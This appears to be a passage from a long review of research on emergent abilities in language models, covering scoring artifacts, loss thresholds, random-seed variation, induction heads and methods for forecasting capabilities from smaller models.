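A model that improves from the first row to the second eliminates three of its five errors, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 eliminates another one and a half errors and raises the score by 49 points. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task, although it had been improving all along.

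The formula for loss leads to the same result. The loss on a token is −ln p, so the exact-match score for an answer of K tokens is

score = exp(−K × loss per token).

If loss falls smoothly as models grow, the score stays near zero while K × loss is much greater than 1, then climbs as that product approaches 1 and drops below it. Longer answers delay the climb because the loss per token has to be lower before the product gets that small. This could explain why five-digit sums needed a larger model than three-digit ones, without any change in how the model adds. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

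Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the first row gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. On a chart, it then looks the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests also hide gradual progress, even though they don't require long answers. A model usually gets a point only if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If the correct option's probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option has 40%, the model still gets no credit.

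Wei and colleagues had considered part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They still thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that multiple-choice scoring also has a cut-off.

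### Testing the objection on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3-family models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required a perfect answer, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer), the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts.

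Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth, though, especially with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest. An abrupt improvement within that gap could produce the same points. The earlier GPT-3 results also suggest that the scoring method doesn't explain the whole improvement. If a correct three-digit sum required getting three independent digits right, an exact-match score under 10% would mean that the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 46% of digits right, while the full model's 80.2% would mean about 93%. That is a large gain for 13 times the parameters, though it looks less dramatic than the gain in exact-match scores.

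The researchers examined where others had reported jumps on BIG-bench. Of the 39 preferred scoring methods used across the benchmark's tasks, at most five showed possible signs of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, so the researchers argue that the jumps should have appeared under the other methods too. They also point out that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten model families, some sharp-looking curves could arise by chance.

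"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer. With this measure, the jumps in score between small and large models disappeared.

In the last set of tests, Schaeffer's team deliberately created jumps in the scores of models that process images. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, the team had noticed that nobody claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and that vision researchers seldom use such strict scores. The team trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The team got a similar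 result with networks that classified handwritten characters when it gave credit only if every character in a series was right.

The image experiments show that a strict score can create a jump where the underlying improvement is gradual, but not that every jump in a language model has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities. The heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in Stanford HAI's account goes well beyond the evidence.

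### Tasks that stay at chance until loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. They also did 28 smaller training runs with different amounts of text. They then plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

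Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, every model stayed near chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2. The 28 smaller runs, none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, never got clearly above chance on any of the four.

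Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained with the first measure. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second model is less overconfident, but neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of that ability, and the models reached it only after crossing the threshold in loss.

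The same argument weakens the evidence from LaMDA. Du and colleagues infer that Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options. If this guess is right, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks shown, and the apparently smooth improvement happened mostly among models that did no better than chance.

A falling loss on the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. A model may learn what kind of phrase belongs after a question, which makes all the options more probable, including the wrong ones. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together for most of training and diverged only near the end.

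This is good evidence that some abilities are absent at first by any measure of how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that they appear suddenly, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The continuous measures covered only the two exams, and Du and colleagues reported exact-match scores for the maths problems, which leaves the ten-token objection open there. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

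*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, attributes some reported cases to scoring, but notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run.

### Which score matters to a user

A smooth measure of performance on a task can have little to do with what someone needs from it. An accountant adding up invoices has no use for 9,413 when the answer is 1,413, though token edit distance treats it as nearly right. The model becomes useful to the accountant only when almost every answer is completely correct, so the steep part of the exact-match curve reflects a real change in what the model is good for. But for an editor correcting a machine translation, each error the model avoids saves a little work, so edit distance is close to the right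 measure and usefulness rises without a jump.

When a model becomes useful can also depend on how easy it is to check its answers. In the ten-token example, a model with 50% accuracy per token succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely to be useful if it gets only one attempt at a question. But if a program can recognise a correct answer, 1,000 independent attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one. A model that scores near zero on a benchmark may therefore still be useful if it can be run many times.

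Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether human ratings of models also jump suddenly as the models grow. In a limited example from the GPT-3 experiments, Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People averaged 76% for the smallest model, between 60% and 68% for the next five, 55% at 13 billion parameters and 52% at 175 billion. The decline was uneven but fairly gradual, so at least one skill that people judged directly did not appear suddenly.

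The objection therefore matters most to people trying to predict an ability before it appears. They can track the probability the model assigns to correct answers, or give partial credit, while exact-match scores are still near zero. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model still needs the score that matches the job, even if that score rises sharply with model size.

### Competing definitions of emergence

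Much of the disagreement comes from researchers defining "emergent" differently. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that such abilities are unpredictable, but the ten-token task meets their definition and the formula predicts its whole curve. Schaeffer and colleagues use a narrower definition, a change in performance that is both sharp and unpredictable, which the ten-token task doesn't meet.

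Du and colleagues define emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as abilities that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This definition allows for small models that acquire an ability through more training, which a definition based on size does not handle well. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. The new definition does not imply that more unexpected abilities will appear, and Du and colleagues caution that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

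*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a stricter proposal, which ties emergence to a mechanism inside the model. It also recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with other scoring methods, with other prompts, and when easy and hard questions are separated. For example, comparing zero-shot with few-shot prompts helps distinguish what a model learned in training from what it picked up from the examples in the prompt.

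None of these definitions depends on what the developer intended. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei writes that emergent abilities are also interesting because developers did not intend them. He adds that nobody has tested every task, so models may have abilities that no one has found.

### Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

The best-documented recent claim of an unintended ability concerns Claude Mythos Preview, whose security skills Anthropic reportedly did not train for directly. Outsiders can't confirm this, but they can test how much the skills improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws in software from building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

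Epoch AI judges the improvement in building exploits to be large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. In Anthropic's own tests, previous models rarely managed one of the most serious kinds of exploit, whereas Mythos Preview often did.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so part of the increase may reflect much higher spending on the search. The security company AISLE claims that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that earlier AI tools had already examined.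 Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

So earlier models seem to have been able to find flaws already, whatever Anthropic trained for. Building exploits looks more like an ability they lacked, and all-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Epoch AI traces much of that improvement to four tests. One of them, ExploitGym, gives credit only for complete success. But ExploitBench gives partial credit in 16 steps, and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are scored by the average number of stages of a long task that the model completes.

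The comparison still can't show that scale produced the skill, because Mythos Preview may differ from its predecessors in much more than size, whereas the GPT-3 models that Brown and colleagues compared differed in little else.

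## Experiments on why an ability appears abruptly

A model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows or trains for longer, but some abilities appear abruptly after a long absence. Strict scoring explains some of these jumps, though others remain under different scoring. To explain the rest, researchers have proposed theories of how models acquire skills, repeated the same training run many times, and examined what changes inside a model as it gains an ability.

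### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small jumps. It assumes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and either has a given piece or lacks it. It also assumes that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that predicting text requires some pieces far more often than others.

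More exactly, the kth most common skill comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If α is 0.4, the tenth skill comes up about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever that skill applies. The reducible loss of a model with the first n skills then depends on the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, loss follows a power law in model size, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

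Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 100 binary digits, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the total loss fell smoothly. The mechanism can therefore work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

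The results were less clear for real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the research group EleutherAI's Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on several skills. But the researchers concede that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual.

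The theory also predicts how the exponents in scaling laws are related. If a model has to meet a skill a fixed number of times before learning it, the exponent for data should equal α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for parameters. With the original Chinchilla constants, the predicted exponent for data is 0.253, not far from the fitted 0.285. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the prediction is 0.258 but the fitted value is 0.366, a much poorer match. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with additional training steps.

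### Combining skills

In the quantization model, skills are independent, but understanding even a short sentence can require several at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a classic example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and knowledge of councils and protests.

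Their theory assumes that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's reducible loss corresponds closely to its mistakes on multiple-choice questions about such passages. It takes the scaling laws as given and does not explain how training produces a skill.

Invented numbers illustrate the main argument. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. If the passages are joined at random into pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a mistake. If scaling halves the error rate to 5%, at most 10% of pairs contain one. The larger model then does as well on pairs of passages as the smaller one did on single passages. Each pair of passages contains random pairs of skills, so the proof that the smaller model reaches a given level of competence on most single skills also shows that the larger model reaches it on most pairs of skills.

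By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the number of skills that a model can handle together takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and so about a hundred times the compute.

This could explain how a model handles combinations of skills that were absent from its training text. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, far more than any training text could contain. Arora and Goyal calculate that if a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, a larger one trained on 10 trillion tokens should be proficient in most combinations of eight.

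However, this guarantee does not cover problems in which one skill has to build on another. The proof joins unrelated passages and adds no new question that depends on both, so a model that rarely makes mistakes on either passage might still fail at such a problem.

The theory also doesn't predict a jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", since performance on most tasks improves gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), however, derives an abrupt transition by assuming that models acquire advanced skills from basic ones instead of directly from text. Whether such a theory predicts a jump therefore depends on its assumptions about the structure of skills, which nobody can yet observe directly in a large model.

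### Training the same model hundreds of times

Training also depends on random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. A number called the random seed fixes these choices for each run. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of different sizes and tested them on longer problems than they had seen in training. For addition, they used 200 random seeds at each size, trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. To make this feasible, they wrote the answers backwards and added hints that marked each digit's position. For counting, they used 250 seeds at each size and asked the models to list every number between two given ones,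 with sequences of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test.

At many sizes, some models mostly failed and the rest mostly succeeded. This split can produce an apparent jump. Suppose, for example, that a failed run always scores 5% and a successful one 90%, and that two laboratories each train one model per size.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Mean score over many runs | Most common score | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
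|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The chance of success rises at every step, and so does the mean score. Even so, Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges at size 8, while Laboratory B would see it appear, vanish and return. With these chances, about 53% of laboratories would see a single clean jump, though not all at the same size, and about 44% would see the score fall at some point.

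The addition experiment followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The one real threshold was that the smallest models never succeeded from any random seed. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, though success was not yet the most common outcome. In counting, single-layer models scored almost perfectly on the sequence lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones, however wide they were. Models therefore needed a minimum size to succeed at all, and above that minimum, size affected how likely they were to succeed.

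Chance can also make larger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, mean accuracy fell before it rose again. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the mean fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

The two groups do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as a model improves. The addition models still formed two groups, although the failures in counting were more spread out.

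#### Partly retrained language models

Training full language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly retrained existing ones. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values, then trained the models further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

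When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of these models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU questions. The smaller models still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group. But the distribution of loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds.

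Random guessing on four options scores 25%, so models near zero had failed to give a valid choice. The split therefore largely separates models that had recovered the answer format from those that hadn't. The original models had also learned both the format and the subject matter before the reset, so the experiment is better evidence about relearning than about how knowledge first appears. Du and colleagues trained models from scratch at three sizes, and all three began to improve on MMLU at nearly the same loss. That suggests luck plays a smaller role, though three runs are too few to measure it.

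Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The practice questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training text gave hints about structure. With one mixture of training sentences, most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the two rules, but some learned the crude rule and scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently.

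### Attention and induction heads

These results don't show what changes inside a model when a run succeeds. One candidate is attention, the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier text. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns a weight to each token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. Before training, these patterns are nearly uniform.

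Two heads in different layers can together copy a sequence. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the earlier head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" carries a mark that it followed "cat". At the final "cat", the later head finds the token with that mark, "sat", and makes it more probable as the next word. Researchers call this later head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

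Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The change also showed up as a small bump in the otherwise smooth loss curve.

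When Olsson and colleagues altered the network design so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the models' use of context. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlations, and they describe the case as circumstantial. If induction heads do play the same role in large models, that would help explain how GPT-3 could pick up a new puzzle from examples in its prompt.

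*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) isolated the mechanism further by training a small transformer to choose the right label from two in its prompt. At first the model learned only to pick one of the two at random. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

An abrupt change can still happen at a predictable time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a simple formula to the number of training steps before induction heads form. Doubling the amount of text processed per step cuts that number by about 28%, and doubling the length of each text cuts it by about a third.

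### Moving an attention pattern to an earlier checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied seeds and attention together. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Every run had saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, so the researchers could look for the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct.

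In one test the model saw a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and had to supply the missing one. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds never learned to do this. All ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters, though at widely varying points in training. On average, larger models learned it earlier. The other tests involved completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. In each case the probability of the right answer, which is a continuous measure, stayed low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints.

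To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it. They ran a prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing only one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most together, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance.

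So the earlier model could already use the right information once it attended to the right place. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the patterns and observed the effect. However, they chose the 16 heads for their effect on one prompt, then used the same prompt to show the combined effect. For most of training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The replacement therefore brought the ability forward by less than 1% of the full run, and a change that looks instantaneous could have been gradual within that interval.

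The timing also varied between prompts for the same task. Scores on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise gradually even if the model learned to answer each question abruptly.

Artificial tasks helped to show why good patterns are hard to find. In one, a model was given 16 binary digits and had to work out whether the sum of eight of them was odd or even, without being told which eight. It made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct digits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Longer inputs made the search harder, and more attention heads made it easier. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right pattern. That could explain why larger models tend to learn sooner, although extra layers brought no benefit on this kind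 of task and sometimes made the results much worse.

### Repeating larger training runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Pythia runs with ten seeds, reports much less variation in its own results. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. However, models with the same average can answer different questions correctly, and agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every model scored at chance on the hardest tests, so the stable averages provide no evidence about abilities that these models were still too small to learn.

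Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They cite an earlier set of ten runs with 7 billion parameters, but such sets are rare. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most of its experiments and three for its most important model, which has 3 billion parameters. The direction of the training method's effect on each broad category of tasks was the same in all three runs, but the method helped on one grammar test in some runs and hurt in others.

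DeepSeek's largest 2026 model has nearly 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Baherwani and colleagues tested. No developer is known to have trained a model that large from many seeds, and given the cost, none is likely to do so just to measure the seed's effect. The small-model results suggest that simple abilities become reliable with size, since all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy digits. An ability that a very large model can barely learn might still depend on the seed, but this extrapolates from tasks such as copying digits to much harder ones.

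The same uncertainty applies to the best-known jumps, such as the one in three-digit arithmetic between the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues reported one model of each size, so we can't tell from the published scores whether a model with 13 billion parameters was too small to learn those sums from that text or would have succeeded with another random seed.

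## Forecasts compared with what happened

Researchers can forecast a larger model's abilities by fitting a curve to the results of smaller ones and extending it. This assumes that the developer will train the larger model in much the same way. Researchers can also ask people who follow the field to forecast the best score in a year's time. Those people have to guess how much developers will spend and which new methods they will find, as well as how much difference scale will make.

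### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Curve-fitting usually takes two steps. Researchers first forecast the larger model's loss from its compute, or from its parameters and training tokens, with a formula such as Chinchilla's. They then convert the loss into a task score with a second curve, fitted to models that have already taken the test. The second curve is often logistic, or S-shaped:

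score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above that score. L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steeply the score rises.

A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. Suppose guessing scores 25% on a test, the best possible score is 95%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 20. The table shows what happens if the larger model's loss turns out 0.02 lower than forecast.

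| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Score if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| 2.1 | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| 1.8 | 93.7% | 94.2% |

The same error in predicted loss changes the score by less than a point at either end of the curve and by seven points in the middle. The original and corrected Chinchilla formulas predict losses that differ by about 0.1 for a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens. At the steepest part of this curve, that difference would change the score by more than 25 points.

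The second curve can also be wrong. If every model tested so far has a loss above 2.2, all their scores lie within about a point of guessing, and researchers can't tell where scores will start to rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Researchers have to forecast this as well as the probability of the right answer, because a wrong answer may still be more probable.

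### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecasts of this kind. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

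For HumanEval, the test of writing Python functions, OpenAI skipped the loss and worked directly from compute. It found an approximate power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model typically passes 10% of the time, so the left-hand side is 2.3, and each tenfold increase in compute halves that number. A thousandfold increase then reduces it to 0.29, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75%. The logarithm lets researchers use the difference between a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 100, although both rates look close to zero on an ordinary chart.

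Forecasting a large model's performance from small models only works if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the company kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

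OpenAI also describes an ability that remained hard to predict. The Hindsight Neglect test measures whether a model can judge a bet without being misled by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Forecasting an ability that no small model has yet

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder case in which every available model still scores at chance. The researchers fine-tuned small models on examples of the task. These models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in a prompt, so fine-tuning revealed the ability in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, the improvement began in even weaker models.

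They described each set of scores with a line that is flat until the loss falls to a threshold E and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score for guessing and A is the slope after the threshold. They then fitted a second formula for how the threshold moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when an untuned model will start to improve.

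Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tests were MMLU, school maths problems, common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the real one.

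That margin is fairly generous, since by the corrected Chinchilla constants, increasing a model from 3 to 13 billion parameters on the same text lowers its loss by only about 0.1, though losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable. Many of the errors were much smaller than the margin. A more useful measure is how much less compute the researchers could use and still predict the threshold correctly. The factor was 4.3 on MMLU and 3.9 on the maths problems, but only 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense. On the maths problems, one forecast failed even though it used more compute than the earliest successful one, probably because of noise.

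If developers increase pretraining compute fourfold each year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite, these factors give six months to a year of notice. OpenAI's forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but it concerned problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would start to improve at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. They also warned that fine-tuning may be less informative about tasks that combine many skills, such as those developers give to autonomous agents.

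### How often a simple curve fits

OpenAI chose which results to chart, so its success doesn't tell us how predictable tasks are in general. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* forecast performance on more than half of the individual tasks with errors below 10%. The errors were much larger for a minority of tasks, a disproportionate share of which were multiple-choice. The analysis also suggests that earlier studies found less regularity partly because they looked at only a few models.

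Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). On 18 of them, or 39%, scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low before climbing steeply.

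The 39% figure depends on the experiment as well as the tasks. For ten of the tasks, Lourie and colleagues could compare the results with those of a second research group that used some of the same training text. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell as scale increased in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference was that the first study offered fewer answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A missing trend can therefore mean that the researchers didn't vary scale enough.

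The text used to measure loss matters too. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on a test of answering questions in conversation, which one looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code. A developer using such curves to choose training data could pick the wrong dataset.

#### Letting a network learn the shape of the curve

Scores averaged over many tasks follow smoother curves than scores on single tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast single-task scores without assuming a particular formula. They trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes the first fifth of a new run, including the task scores so far and the model's probabilities on individual tokens, and forecasts the task scores for the rest of the run.

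The network's forecasts were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later loss, which a real forecast would have to predict first. The network had learned from models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the test included models with up to 12 billion and one with a different design. It also did well on 13 tasks that the researchers had withheld from its training.

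However, a version given only the earlier task scores achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Much of the advantage therefore comes from using data from the run being forecast, which the logistic curves did not use. Forecasting a whole run from its first fifth also reaches only five times the compute already used, and the developer has to start the expensive run before making the forecast. The tests covered only classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers, so they don't show whether the method would work for writing programs or carrying out long jobs.

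Some scores also varied little, which the average error doesn't show. On MMLU, using the average score in the training records as the prediction gave an error of 3.9 points, only slightly worse than the logistic curve's 3.6. The network's error was 2.0. Developers choosing between two runs after the first fifth of training would have picked the one with the higher final score 76.6% of the time using the network and 63.7% using the logistic curves.

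#### Getting more out of tiny models

Some failures of extrapolation may come from badly tuned small models. Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but they needed 256 to forecast accurately.

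Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of combinations that came within a small margin of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who puts the same modest effort into tuning at every size will therefore handicap the smallest models most, which bends the fitted curve.

Distant forecasts remained unreliable even with careful tuning. When the researchers fitted the curve repeatedly to different samples of 128 runs, the results agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. The researchers also forecast loss rather than abilities. They argue that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. A loss forecast can therefore help a developer choose between two designs, but not predict what the better one will be able to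 do.

### What people expected in 2021 and 2022

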